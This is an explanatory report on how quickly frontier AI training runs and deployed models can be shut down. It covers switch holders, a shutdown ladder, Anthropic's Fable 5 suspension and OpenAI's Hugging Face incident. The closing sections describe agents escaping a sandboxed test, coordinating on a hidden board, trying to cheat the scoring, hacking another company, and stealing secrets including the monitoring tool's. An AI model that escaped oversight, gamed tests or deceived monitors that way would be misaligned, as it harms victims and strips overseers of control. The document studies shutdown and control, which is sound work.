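# Could frontier AI training runs and deployed models be halted within hours?

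## What would have to stop, and who is able to stop it?

An AI kill switch, or emergency shutdown, lets people quickly stop an AI system they believe is causing harm. Heavy industry has long had similar devices, such as the safety systems that halt a process at a refinery or chemical plant when conditions become hazardous. *AI Kill Switches*, a November 2026 explainer by Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), starts from this comparison because American lawmakers have recently proposed requiring something similar for AI. The proposals mostly concern frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time.

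In *What even is an AI kill switch?* (September 2026), Hall asked several researchers about the idea of a kill switch for AI. Mark Nitzberg, who directs the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley, said that a factory has one big switch for all its machines, but that for AI such a switch is still more an aspiration than a reality. Michael Vermeer, a physical scientist at the research institute RAND, thought a local cutoff was probably trivial (someone unplugs a cable) and a global one almost impossible. Both of Vermeer's answers can be right because they concern different sets of machines. Whether frontier AI could be halted within hours therefore depends on which computing jobs have to stop, how many hours are available, and who has to cooperate.

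A modern AI model is stored as a file containing its weights, the numbers that training produces. Anyone with the file and enough suitable chips can run the model. A training run produces or improves the weights by adjusting them repeatedly so that the model does better at its tasks. For a frontier model, this takes thousands of AI chips (processors built for such arithmetic, mostly graphics processing units, or GPUs) working together for weeks or months. Hardware fails often at that scale, so engineers regularly save a checkpoint, a copy of the run's state from which they can resume. Inference is running the finished model, whether to answer a question or to work as an agent, which carries out tasks by operating other software. Training runs and inference are both workloads, or computing jobs. Halting them here means stopping a specified set of workloads and keeping them stopped.

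### One model, from the training cluster to the download

Mistral Large 4 publicly went through most of the stages of a model's life in a single autumn. It has a trillion weights, though it was not the most capable model of 2026. Mistral, a Paris company, trained it on 3,800 Nvidia GPUs in its own European data centers, so one company controlled both the software and the machines during training. The training took roughly two months, according to *Mistral debuts Large 4 ‘Le Chonk', a 1-trillion parameter text output model* (Franzen, 2026).

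On October 6, 2026, Mistral opened a public preview of Large 4 on the same infrastructure. Customers sent requests over the internet through an API and never held the weights. During the preview, Mistral trained the model for three more weeks with reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from scores on its own attempts. Stopping Large 4 in mid-October would therefore have required stopping both a training workload and an inference service, though one company could still have stopped both.

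That stopped being true at the end of the month, when Mistral released the weights for anyone to download, modify and run. A compressed version runs on four of Nvidia's B200 or B300 GPUs (Stanciuc, 2026, *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model*). That is about a thousandth of the number of chips that trained it. At half a byte per weight, a trillion weights take up about 500 gigabytes, which fits on one ordinary disk. *Open Language Models* (Lambert, 2026) defines open weights by this freedom to download and run them, and contrasts such models with Claude and GPT, which the public can reach only through an API. Mistral markets this freedom as a safeguard, and warned in its October announcement that losing access to a model during a security incident can itself become a critical risk. Customers with that worry are paying partly for a model that nobody else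 can switch off.

Outside clouds fall between the developer's own servers and the free download. These companies rent out computing power and often sell access to other companies' models. Mistral named ten outlets for its earlier Mistral 3 family, nine of which belonged to other companies, including Amazon, Microsoft and IBM. Outside clouds also offer closed models. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, Amazon's cloud business offered it through two services (AWS, 2026), and Google Cloud offered it too (Gerstenhaber, 2026, *Claude Fable 5*).

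A developer does not necessarily control the machines that run its models on a cloud provider's platform. Amazon Bedrock, an AWS service, keeps each developer's models in a dedicated account that the developer cannot enter, according to AWS's *Does Amazon Bedrock share input and output data with model providers*. AWS presents this as protection for customers' data, but it presumably also means that a developer who wanted to stop its own model on Bedrock would have to ask AWS to do it.

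In a private deployment, the customer runs a closed model in its own environment, which the developer may be unable to reach. *Anthropic: No "kill switch" for AI in classified settings* (Axios, 2026) reports that Anthropic told a federal appeals court in April 2026 that it has no view of its models and no kill switch for them once the Pentagon has deployed them. Newsday's account of the same filing concerns Claude on classified military networks. Anthropic had an interest in making this claim, because it was fighting the Pentagon's decision to label it a supply chain risk. The claim is still plausible, because a developer cannot send a stop command to machines it cannot reach.

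### Who holds a switch

The developer can use its control plane, the management software that starts, stops and routes workloads, to revoke customers' access and stop whatever runs on servers it controls. A cloud provider can use its own control plane against a tenant or customer. Under the abuse rules in *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*, AWS may suspend a customer's access to a single model or to all of Bedrock. The data center operator, sometimes a third company that only rents out space, power and cooling, can turn off the equipment in its building. Network carriers can cut the building's connections, which leaves the chips running but prevents an agent inside from acting on anything outside. The electric utility can cut grid power, although backup power may keep the machines running.

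The chip maker's switch is mostly a proposal. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* describes a 2024 design from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, for chips that would stop or slow down without a signed, expiring operating license. Nitzberg suggested a similar design to Hall, in which a message has to arrive every minute. According to Axios, versions of the technology exist but would need hardening against sophisticated attempts to bypass them.

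*Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026), a Brown University white paper of October 28, arranges the other switches in a series of escalating responses. It addresses loss of control, when human oversight no longer adequately constrains an AI system, and covers only the United States.

| Rung | Action | Who acts | Why it might fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Detection and monitoring | Developer, deployer | The system conceals what it does, or nobody watches closely enough |
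| 2 | Voluntary network disconnection or revoking credentials | Developer, cloud provider | The agent has credentials or accounts that no human knows about |
| 3 | Shutting down the model | Developer | Copies already run on infrastructure outside the developer's control |
| 4 | Shutting down the facility | Data center operator | The operator is unwilling, unreachable or compromised, and a court order takes time |
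| 5 | Compelled network disconnection | Transit providers, internet exchanges, colocation operators | Many private parties hold the network paths, one missed path is a problem, and legal powers are ill-suited or untested |
| 6 | Disconnection from the grid | Utility, grid operator, government | Backup power takes over, or the agent uses computers outside US jurisdiction |

Rung 1 of the ladder, noticing a problem, stops nothing by itself, but without it people have no reason to use the other five rungs. The higher rungs cost more and affect more bystanders, but they do not reliably stop more systems. If a copy is running in another country, an American utility may be as unable to stop it as the developer is.

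The rungs also do not fail independently. Colgan and colleagues point out that a capable system could persuade, deceive or coerce the people who would otherwise order a shutdown, or could feed them false monitoring data so that nobody thinks anything is wrong. If that is right, multiplying six small probabilities of failure would greatly understate the chance that all six rungs fail, at least against a system that is trying to stay on. The rungs would probably be closer to independent against an ordinary malfunction or a human criminal misusing a model.

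Each rung of the ladder covers a range of actions. Feldgoise and colleagues write that somebody has technical control of an intervention at every level of the technology, and that the intervention may be narrow or blunt. A network intervention can block one address temporarily or cut the links between many. A data center intervention can disconnect a single chip or the entire site. Software offers the same range. Axios describes a Salesforce product that lets an operator halt one request, one session, one agent or a whole company's account. Some interventions mainly affect one kind of workload. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) includes limits on the connections between chips among the controls that data centers could adopt. Slow connections would cripple a large training run, whose chips must constantly exchange results, but do much less harm to small jobs.

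The right intervention depends on the incident. If a criminal is misusing a commercial model, Feldgoise and colleagues would consider blocking an address or restricting access to the API. An agent that has escaped its container without its operator's knowledge may call for several broad measures at once, and for coordination among the companies able to carry them out. Broad measures also hurt bystanders. The forum post *Can't we just unplug it?* adds that once people depend on a system, some of them have a reason to resist its removal, and it becomes unclear who the "we" in the title is.

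### What counts as stopped

"Shut it down" can mean ending access to a model, ending its computation, or removing its weights. Different people can do each of these, and each leaves something different behind.

Ending access means that users can no longer reach the model. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) describes this as the AI company's response to an emergency and notes that companies have already done it in comparatively minor incidents. It works well when a customer is causing the problem, but it does not stop a training run, which has no customers, or an agent that the developer is running for itself.

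Ending computation means the chips stop working on the job. The same paper assigns a version of this to the providers of computing power, who can suspend the hardware an escaped model would need to spread. If this succeeds, the model stops running, but its weights are still on a disk, as are the checkpoints of an interrupted training run, and anyone with the right access could start them again an hour later. Keeping a workload stopped therefore requires some continuing control over the files or the machines.

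Removing the weights means deleting every copy. It is the most lasting of these steps and the hardest to confirm, since the model can be restored from a single forgotten backup. If the public has already downloaded the model, nobody has a list of the copies. An emergency does not always call for deletion. Investigators may want to examine the model, and a developer that trained it for months will be reluctant to delete it on suspicion alone. It seems more sensible to shut down the dangerous workload first and decide later whether to delete the weights, provided that someone secures them in the meantime.

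Even deleting a model completely would not undo the consequences of what it had done, such as stealing passwords. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) argues that other people and systems may already have acted on what a model produced, so switching off the original would help but would not stop the wider process. In *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, Gruetzemacher (2026) separates incidents in which regaining control would be extremely costly from those in which it would be impossible. Off switches are useful in the first kind of incident.

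### Time to halt and coverage

The speed of a shutdown command is the figure that people most readily quote, and it describes one stage out of six. Time to halt runs from the start of the dangerous activity to a confirmed stop:

time to halt = detecting + attributing + deciding + locating + executing + verifying

Detecting is noticing that something is wrong. Attributing is working out which AI system, if any, is responsible. Deciding ends when someone with the authority to stop the system gives the order. Locating means finding the machines and the people who control them, executing is the stop itself, and verifying is checking that it worked. Some stages can overlap, as when engineers look for the machines while executives are still deciding, and then only the extra elapsed time counts toward the total. Feldgoise and colleagues want officials ordering a shutdown to answer where the incident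 comes from, which intervention would halt it with the least disruption, who owns that intervention and how to contact them, and how anyone will verify the result. Most of these questions fall outside the executing stage.

Coverage is the share of the relevant workloads or copies that a halt reaches. It is a separate measure from time to halt, and people who see a good score on one can overlook a bad score on the other.

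In a hypothetical case, 1,000 copies of an agent are running on several clouds and breaking into companies' networks. The developer has a shutdown command that takes five minutes, but nobody notices the break-ins for a week. Investigators then need 10 hours to trace them to the agent, executives need 4 hours to decide to shut it down, and engineers need 8 hours to find the copies and, after running the command, 2 hours to check that it worked. The halt takes eight days and five minutes in total, and an instant command would shorten it by only five minutes.

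Suppose also that the engineers found only 900 of the 1,000 copies. Coverage is then 90 percent. If the other 100 carry on, the break-ins continue at about a tenth of their former rate, which might be tolerable for a while. But if the remaining copies can start new ones and their number doubles every day, there are 1,600 after four days, more than before the shutdown, so by the definition above there was no halt.

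The doubling time is made up, and real systems may not behave like this one, but the example shows how the hard-to-unplug properties in *Can't we just unplug it?* affect a shutdown. Detection takes longer if a system's activity goes unnoticed, and a system that acts very fast leaves less time for every stage. Dependence on a system slows the decision to stop it. Redundancy and the ability to spread lower coverage, and an ability to defend itself can interfere at any stage. A faster shutdown command helps with only some of these problems, and *Can't we just unplug it?* describes quicker ways to shut down servers and data centers as a minor palliative. That seems too harsh when someone is already watching the workload and the machines' owner is ready to act, because execution may then be most of the delay.

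## How fast can a developer stop its own models and training runs?

A model is easiest to stop when its developer runs it on its own servers, because the developer can see the workload, has the passwords, and needs nobody's permission. The time needed then depends on how quickly people act and how quickly the software stops. In the best-documented case so far, nearly all of the delay seems to have come from people.

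### How a request reaches a model

A user's request passes through several layers of ordinary software before it reaches an AI chip. First, a gateway receives the request from the internet, checks the customer's API key (a long password that identifies the account), enforces usage limits and reads which model the customer wants. A router then sends the request to a group of servers that runs that model and has spare capacity. Each group holds a complete copy of the model's weights in its chips' memory and produces the answer piece by piece. A popular model may have many such groups in several data centers. Companies build these layers differently, but a developer can usually stop requests at any of them.

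A developer can cut off a single customer by revoking their API key. The gateway then rejects any new request that uses the key, while other customers keep their access. This can take effect within seconds, or within minutes if the gateway keeps a temporary list of keys it has already checked. Revoking a key is less effective against a criminal who has many accounts, and it doesn't address a fault in the model itself.

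Engineers can cut off all customers' access to a model by removing its route. They delete the model's name from the router's list, or point the name at a different model, so that new requests no longer reach the old one. This is a small configuration change, which the control plane copies to every site. However, the server groups keep running with the weights loaded, and they will answer any request that reaches them by another path, which the company's own researchers may well have. Restoring the route is about as easy as removing it.

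Ending the server processes stops the computation, cuts off answers in progress and clears the weights from the chips' memory. But large services often run under orchestration software such as Kubernetes, which keeps a set number of copies of each program running and replaces any that die, since a dead process is normally a fault. An engineer therefore has to set that number to zero rather than kill the processes one by one. Kubernetes then shuts the copies down, by default giving each one 30 seconds to finish. Reloading the weights from storage usually takes minutes.

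Stopping a model may not stop everything its agents are doing. The model chooses an agent's next action, but an ordinary program, often on the customer's own computer, carries it out and sends back the result with the next request. Once the model is stopped, that program receives no more instructions from it, but a script the agent has already started will still run until it finishes. If the customer has configured a second model as a fallback, the agent may continue with that one.

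Some stops need no human. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes monitoring software for Astra, a model the company was about to release that September. The software automatically stops a task when the model's reasoning or actions look unauthorized. Users of ChatGPT and the coding tool Codex may be able to review the action and continue, but a task sent through the API just stops. OpenAI expects the software to interrupt some legitimate work by mistake. It can tolerate this because each mistake stops one task for one user, whereas mistakenly removing the route would cut off every customer from the model.

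### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On June 9, 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share one underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went to a small number of partners for defensive cybersecurity. At 5:21 pm Eastern time on Friday, June 12, the US government directed Anthropic to suspend all access to both models by foreign nationals. That evening, Anthropic announced in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that it was disabling both models, but no others, for all customers.

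Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) traces the directive to a report by Amazon researchers, who had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and used the model to identify software vulnerabilities. In one case, the model produced code showing how to exploit a flaw. Anthropic considered the finding minor because its tests showed that weaker models could do the same things. It obeyed the order but objected to it publicly.

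The directive covered all foreign nationals, including those in the United States and on Anthropic's own staff. It took effect immediately, and Anthropic had no reliable way to verify users' nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's client note, *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, points out that logins are only part of the difficulty. Requests also come from internal tools and autonomous agents that companies have built the model into, and a workforce of many nationalities can share one API key. A broad stop would probably also be faster than a narrow one in other emergencies where nobody can yet tell the dangerous users from the rest.

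Neither of Anthropic's two accounts gives the time the models stopped answering, but outsiders recorded much of the evening. Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI, ran a script that sent Fable 5 a one-word greeting about once a minute until it failed. Monitoring sites that copy companies' status notices preserved some of the announcements, including those from Anthropic (Pulsetic's *We’ve suspended access to Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5*, 2026), AWS (Pingoru's *Amazon Bedrock — N. Virginia*, 2026) and the workplace software company Notion (Pulsetic's *Notion Status · History · Incident #4596*, 2026). The times below assume that Pulsetic's clock shows Coordinated Universal Time, four hours ahead of Eastern time in June.

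| Eastern time, June 12 | After the directive | Event | Recorded by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5:21 pm | 0 | Anthropic receives the directive | Anthropic |
| 8:50 pm | 3 h 29 min | Anthropic's status page announces the suspension | Pulsetic |
| 9:01 pm | 3 h 40 min | Fable 5 still answers in Claude.ai and Claude Code | Willison |
| 9:26 pm | 4 h 5 min | AWS announces that Anthropic has asked it to revoke access for all users in all regions | Pingoru |
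| 9:59 pm | 4 h 38 min | Anthropic's API refuses a request for Fable 5 | Willison |
| 11:04 pm | 5 h 43 min | Notion announces that it has disabled Fable 5 in its product | Pulsetic |

The firmest cut-off time is therefore 4 hours and 38 minutes after the directive, for the API, and it rests on one user's log. It roughly matches the account in the newsletter Confluence (2026), whose team lost the model "within an hour or so" of Anthropic's announcement. Claude.ai, the consumer service, and Claude Code, the programming tool, lost the models sometime after 9:01. Google Cloud and Microsoft Foundry must have lost them too, since Anthropic promised on June 30 to re-enable them there, but it gave no cut-off time for either.

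Willison's log also suggests that Anthropic removed the model's API route and left customers' keys active. The API answered normally at 9:57:59 and returned a "not found" error to the next request, a minute later. The error message recommended Claude Opus 4.8, an older model, and linked to Anthropic's statement. A revoked key would normally have produced an authentication error, and Anthropic's other models kept working.

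If the switch took about a minute, at least for this user, then over four and a half hours were spent on other things. Someone had to read the letter, establish that filtering by nationality was impossible, contact the cloud companies and write the notices. Anthropic's accounts do not give the time each step took. The company considered the danger small, so it may have moved more slowly than it would have if the model had been attacking a hospital. The figure is best read as what a cooperative company managed on a Friday evening, with no rehearsal that anyone has described. A prepared company could presumably do better.

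For more than an hour, Anthropic's status page reported a suspension while at least one paying customer still had access. Repeatedly sending a greeting, as Willison did, was a better way to verify the halt than checking the status page. A regulator could run the same kind of test on every service and region for almost nothing, but it would not detect use inside the company.

On Amazon Bedrock, Anthropic did have to ask AWS to act, as one would expect, since developers have no access to the service's model accounts. Further downstream, GitHub (2026) suspended Fable 5 the same day in every version of its coding assistant, Copilot, and Vercel's *Claude Fable 5 access suspended on AI Gateway* announced the same for a service that passes requests on to many developers' models. GitLab's *Duo* (2026), an incident report, shows that the cut-off worked even when a downstream company had not yet reacted.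 GitLab's users could still select Fable 5 but got only errors until engineers removed the model from the menu.

Notion instead moved customers' agents from Fable 5 to Opus 4.8, which kept them working, as customers presumably wanted. But if an agent is dangerous because of its instructions or the passwords it holds, replacing its model with a slightly weaker one may leave much of the danger in place. Greenberg Traurig advised companies to look for such fallback routes, and for aliases that might still point to a suspended model. Its advice concerned legal compliance, but an engineer trying to stop a runaway agent would also need to find these routes and aliases.

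Access returned in stages. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that on June 26 the Commerce Department dropped the license requirement for Mythos 5 for a list of named organizations. The government lifted the controls on both models on June 30, and Anthropic began restoring Fable 5 to the public on July 1. A test in Classmethod's *利用再開された「Claude Fable 5」をAmazon Bedrockで検証してみた* (2026) found it working on Bedrock by 2:50 am Eastern time that day. A return this quick means the weights had stayed where the companies could load them. During the suspension Anthropic also trained a new classifier (a smaller AI system that screens requests) and found that it blocked Amazon's technique in over 99 percent of cases, a test that presumably required running the model. So although access ended on June 12, the computation probably never stopped altogether.

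### A license requirement that worked as an off switch

The directive was an "is informed" letter, which the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security uses to tell a single company, confidentially, that it now needs a license for particular exports. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick signed it. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) gives its two legal grounds: a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security, and a regulation against the diversion of goods to military intelligence users in countries of concern, including China and Russia. Under the letter, Anthropic needed a license before it could give any foreign person anywhere access to either model. The letter did not itself order a shutdown, but Anthropic had no license and could not tell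 which users were foreign.

The procedure was fast partly because it skipped steps. Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary who runs the bureau, told a House committee in July that the order had not gone through interagency review and that the law did not require it, according to S&P Global (2026). The letter also gave Anthropic no details of the security concern.

Its legal basis is doubtful because answering a prompt may not count as an export. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that it probably does not, because the user never sees the model's weights or source code, and the bureau has treated cloud computing as a service outside the export rules. Mayer Brown adds that three of the bureau's advisory opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, treat remote access the same way, and that a bill pending in Congress would grant the authority assumed in the letter. The government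 could reply that access gives away some of the technology, because foreign laboratories can train an imitation on a model's answers, a technique called distillation. The Harvard essay argues that this reply is weak because export rules do not count giving a foreign national in the United States a finished program as an export, even though engineers can sometimes laboriously reconstruct its source code.

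Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued on June 23 to overturn the directive, a week before the government withdrew the controls. Anthropic had complied on the evening it received the directive. A less willing developer would have had reasonable arguments for keeping the model up while it went to court, so the 4 hours and 38 minutes would be a poor guide to how long that developer would take.

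Many other conditions were also favorable. Anthropic's own systems were intact, so its engineers could trust the commands they gave. The cloud companies did what it asked, and the model did not resist. The order did not require anyone to delete the weights or find copies of them, and it did not require the company to stop any training.

### Stopping a training run

Training is usually synchronous, meaning that thousands of chips work through the run in step. Each group of chips processes its own batch of training text and calculates how the weights should change. The groups then exchange and average their results, and all make the same change to the weights. No group can start the next step until every group has finished the current one, so if a single chip fails, the others finish what they are doing and wait.

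A job scheduler, the software that assigns a cluster's machines to jobs, can treat a training run as one job even when it occupies thousands of machines. To stop the run, an engineer with the right permissions enters one command with the job's number. The scheduler signals the program on each machine to exit, waits briefly and kills whatever is still running. In Slurm, a widely used open-source scheduler, the wait is 30 seconds by default. Confirming that the chips are idle and saving a last checkpoint, if the engineer wants one, take a little longer, but a developer should be able to stop an ordinary run within minutes.

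The checkpoint that survives is more than a copy of the weights. A common training method also keeps two running averages for every weight, which determine how large its next change will be. If the weight and both averages take up 4 bytes each, the arithmetic is simple:

checkpoint size = 3 numbers × 4 bytes = 12 bytes per weight

For a model with a trillion weights, that comes to 12 terabytes, 24 times the size of the compressed Mistral Large 4. The checkpoint also records how far the run has got through its training data. The developer can use the checkpoint to resume the run almost as if it had never stopped. If the run saves a checkpoint every hour, the developer loses half an hour of work on average when a run is suddenly cancelled.

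Someone who has the checkpoint can also discard the running averages and use the weights for inference. A partly trained model is less capable than a finished one, but late in a run the difference may be small. Cancelling the job therefore leaves behind both a way to resume training and a working model.

Large training runs often stop unexpectedly. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports 466 interruptions during 54 days of training Meta's largest Llama 3 model on 16,384 Nvidia H100 GPUs. Meta had planned 47 of them, for maintenance and changes to the setup. The other 419 were unplanned, about one every three hours, and most were due to confirmed or suspected hardware faults. Useful training still took up more than 90 percent of the time, and Meta trained the model successfully.

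A developer that stops a run for two hours over a suspicious reading that proves to be a false alarm loses about as much as it would on a bad day of routine hardware failures. If the checkpoints are sound, an abrupt stop will not ruin months of work.

Only three interruptions in those 54 days required significant manual work from Meta's engineers. Software handled the rest, restarting the run from a checkpoint. Because this kind of automation responds to a sudden stop by restarting the run, an engineer who wants to keep it stopped has to turn off the automatic restart as well as cancel the job. The engineer may also have to block access to the checkpoints so that a colleague does not resubmit the run.

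Clusters have grown much larger since 2024. If chips failed as often as Meta's did, a run on 100,000 of them would be interrupted about every half hour, so developers have a strong reason to build systems that keep running without a broken machine. Such systems make it harder to stop a run by disabling a few machines, but the run's scheduler can still cancel the job on all of them.

### Runs with many parts

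One command is less likely to stop a reinforcement learning run, because the run combines several workloads. One set of servers runs the current version of the model as it attempts tasks, which may involve executing code it has written in a sandbox (an isolated computing environment) or using tools that reach the internet. Other programs score the attempts. A separate set of chips adjusts the weights according to the scores and sends the new weights to the servers running the model. In many designs, these parts do not wait for one another.

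If an engineer cancels only the job that adjusts the weights during reinforcement learning, the model stops learning, but the copies attempting tasks may continue until someone ends their jobs too. This matters more than in ordinary training on text, where the model only predicts the next word, because in reinforcement learning the unfinished model is already working as an agent. When the worry is what it might do to other people's computers, the inference jobs running those copies are the ones to stop first.

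Training across several sites can also make a run harder to stop. Google reported in *Gemini* (2023) that it had trained its largest model of that year synchronously across multiple data centers. In a synchronous run, stopping one site stalls the others. Other methods let the sites work separately for long stretches. In *DiLoCo* (2023), Douillard and colleagues trained small language models on eight groups of machines that exchanged results only once every 500 steps, and the training tolerated the loss of some groups. A frontier run trained this way would continue after one site shut down, so engineers would have to cancel it at each site, perhaps through separate schedulers. A company that owns all the sites can at least prepare the commands in advance.

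The least predictable case is an agent that starts jobs itself. An agent that does research for a developer needs permission to submit experiments to the scheduler, and closing the agent's session does not cancel those experiments. One of them might start an inference server, or another agent with its own permissions. Engineers would need a record of which agent submitted which job, and they would have to freeze the agents' credentials before cancelling anything, or new jobs could appear while they cancelled the old ones. They could instead freeze the entire queue, which is faster and more reliable but also stops everyone else's research, including the work of people investigating the incident.

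### OpenAI's pause in the summer of 2026

OpenAI faced a similar sorting problem after the Hugging Face incident, in which agents taking a cybersecurity test compromised another company's systems. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company immediately paused inference by frontier models in its research clusters for runs that could execute code or use tools with internet access. Inference is the part of these training runs in which the models act. OpenAI restored a more limited and secure way to execute code "fairly quickly", then reviewed each workload to decide whether it could resume.

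In a longer pause, OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment, including some of Astra's training, while it strengthened the isolation of its research systems and extended its monitoring. It held back its largest planned reinforcement learning run longer, restarting it on August 28. Smaller training runs and evaluations continued under stricter controls. Some Astra work met the new security requirements and could proceed, but on August 18 a significant number of Astra workloads were still waiting to move to safer systems. On September 1 OpenAI was still holding back some small experimental runs.

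The reasons for the pause overlap. By August 7 OpenAI had preliminary evidence that Astra might reach the "Critical" level of cybersecurity risk in its Preparedness Framework. Fortune (2026) reports that this internal policy committed the company to pausing development at that level. Astra was not involved in the Hugging Face incident, and OpenAI told reporters that its new safeguards were not a direct reaction to it. However, OpenAI's September account places the two-week pause right after the incident. Both may be true if the company already wanted the safeguards and the incident determined the timing.

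The pause was also voluntary. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) notes that in February Anthropic had weakened its earlier commitment to pause training. OpenAI acknowledged that the security work had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research", and most of that cost came from restarting safely, since each workload needed a review and some needed rebuilding. A developer that expects a stop of a few minutes to lead to weeks of reviews has a reason to hesitate before ordering one.

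The episode is weak evidence about speed because OpenAI did not say when the two weeks began or how long the runs took to stop. It does show that a leading developer could stop its riskiest training and keep the rest going, at least when its own staff were in control and could choose the order in which runs stopped.

OpenAI did publish time targets for future cases. It aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes after its monitoring system flags concerning activity. If the system identifies a likely violation of a critical security boundary, it pages the safety, security and research teams. OpenAI expects them to pause the activity unless they can conclusively show within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false. Pausing when in doubt is a sensible default when a cancelled run can resume from a checkpoint. If everyone meets the targets, the pause begins about an hour after the system first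 flags the problem. That hour excludes any time before the system detects the activity, and before the summer of 2026 OpenAI had not applied such monitoring to every run that used tools.

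## How long would it take to notice and decide?

When Anthropic withdrew Fable 5 in June 2026, the government had told it by letter what to restrict. Few emergencies will begin that way, so someone will usually have to notice that a model is misbehaving and decide that the trouble justifies a shutdown. In July 2026, OpenAI took more than eleven days to do this, even though the agents involved were running on its own machines.

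### The Hugging Face incident

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of how well a model can exploit flaws in software. OpenAI had turned off some of its usual safeguards to measure the models' full ability, and ran the test in an environment that was supposed to have no internet access. Some agents still reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. An unreleased research model carried out most of the attack, and GPT-5.6 Sol played a smaller part.

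Three outside researchers from the evaluation groups METR and Redwood Research examined the agents' records. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents in experiments that started on July 8. About 1,200 of them exchanged messages on a board that OpenAI had not intended to exist, and about 700 joined the attack. They seem mainly to have been trying to learn how the test was scored so that they could cheat.

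The dates below come from OpenAI's technical report on the incident and from Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026).

| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| June 27 | A monitoring tool flags agents scanning OpenAI's internal network, and on-call staff advise that the test need not stop |
| July 5 | Responders find that agents have taken over an internal server, and take it offline |
| July 7 | OpenAI resumes its cybersecurity tests |
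| July 8, 00:06 | Agents reach the internet from the rebuilt environment |
| July 11, 04:38 | A Hugging Face server gives an agent confidential data |
| July 11, 16:07 | An agent runs its first command on a Hugging Face server |
| July 13 | Last activity against Hugging Face that OpenAI dates |
| Week of July 13 | Hugging Face detects the intrusion |
| July 16 | Hugging Face discloses it publicly, without knowing whose model was responsible |
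| July 19, 12:03 | A monitoring tool alerts OpenAI to unusual activity on its own systems |
| July 19, 17:37 | Responders begin stopping the tests |
| July 20 | OpenAI connects its agents to the Hugging Face intrusion and blocks new runs of the test |
| July 23 | OpenAI's staff report all workloads of the research model's family shut down |
| July 29 | OpenAI finds and shuts down one more checkpoint from that family |

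The shutdown began 11 days, 17 hours and 31 minutes after the agents reached the internet on July 8. About 98 percent of that time had passed before the July 19 alert, so a faster shutdown command would barely have shortened it.

The shutdown also came too late to protect Hugging Face. Many of the agents' runs had ended by the morning of July 12, according to Wijk and colleagues, and Hugging Face itself removed the intruders from its systems. On July 19, OpenAI's responders interrupted a later attack by agents on OpenAI's own infrastructure. While investigating it, they discovered the earlier attack on Hugging Face.

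Five and a half hours from alert to shutdown is fairly quick for a Sunday, but it gave the agents time to expand their access. Within 2 hours and 40 minutes of the alert, they had stolen credentials and used them to read 956 stored secrets, including some belonging to OpenAI's cybersecurity monitoring tool. An hour later they controlled one of the underlying machines, and by 16:48 they had created an administrator account. An intruder with access like this might eventually be able to prevent the people trying to stop it from seeing what it is doing.

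OpenAI had also seen warning signs much earlier. Around May 26, an internal team noticed disallowed internet access and messages between agents. On June 27, two weeks before the break-in, responders traced the network scanning to an ExploitGym run, and the on-call staff let it continue. On July 5, responders found that agents had administrator-level control of a server, and OpenAI restarted its cybersecurity tests two days later. The leaders responsible for incident response still did not know about the message board or understand its significance.

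OpenAI acknowledges that, with hindsight, some of these signals could have triggered an earlier response. Alerts about hacking are expected in a test that asks models to hack, so the mistake is understandable. Stephen Casper, who teaches public policy at Harvard, was nevertheless surprised that OpenAI had not been monitoring agents' whole sequences of actions. He says in Scientific American's *The real danger in OpenAI’s Hugging Face hack* that such monitoring should be standard. Single actions in a hacking test can look normal even when the whole sequence takes the agent outside the test.

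Hugging Face noticed sooner, using a language model to sort through its security alerts. The intruders had spread through its systems over a weekend, and it has since changed its alerting so that a serious signal pages someone within minutes on any day of the week. An intrusion like this can go unnoticed partly because it may break very little. Hugging Face told Fortune (2026) that most of the 17,600 actions in the attack failed, and that the agents sent every destructive cloud command in a mode that only simulates the result. At OpenAI, by contrast, the agents used a server so heavily that it went down on July 4, which led responders to discover the takeover.

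Hugging Face knew about the attack but did not know whom to call. It had logged thousands of actions but could not tell whether they came from a commercial model or an open-weight one. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on July 17, but only as a customer worried about its own data. The companies made the connection on July 20, when OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among its agents' files and the two shared what they knew. By then OpenAI had already begun stopping the tests, which it could do without knowing whom its agents had attacked. A victim or a government would have needed to know who was running the agents before asking anyone to stop them.

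### Pausing by default

Under OpenAI's new rule, a run pauses unless responders show within 30 minutes that a serious alert is a false alarm, so it pauses if the evidence is unclear or the responders disagree. Previously, someone needed a reason to stop a run. OpenAI is also working on software that would end a test if nobody responds to the alert, since the run would otherwise continue.

The rule might have stopped the June 27 run, depending on what counts as a false alarm. The responders had correctly identified the source of the scanning. If staff treat an alert as false once they know its source, they could follow the new rule and still let the run continue. An early scan may also be too minor to trigger the rule.

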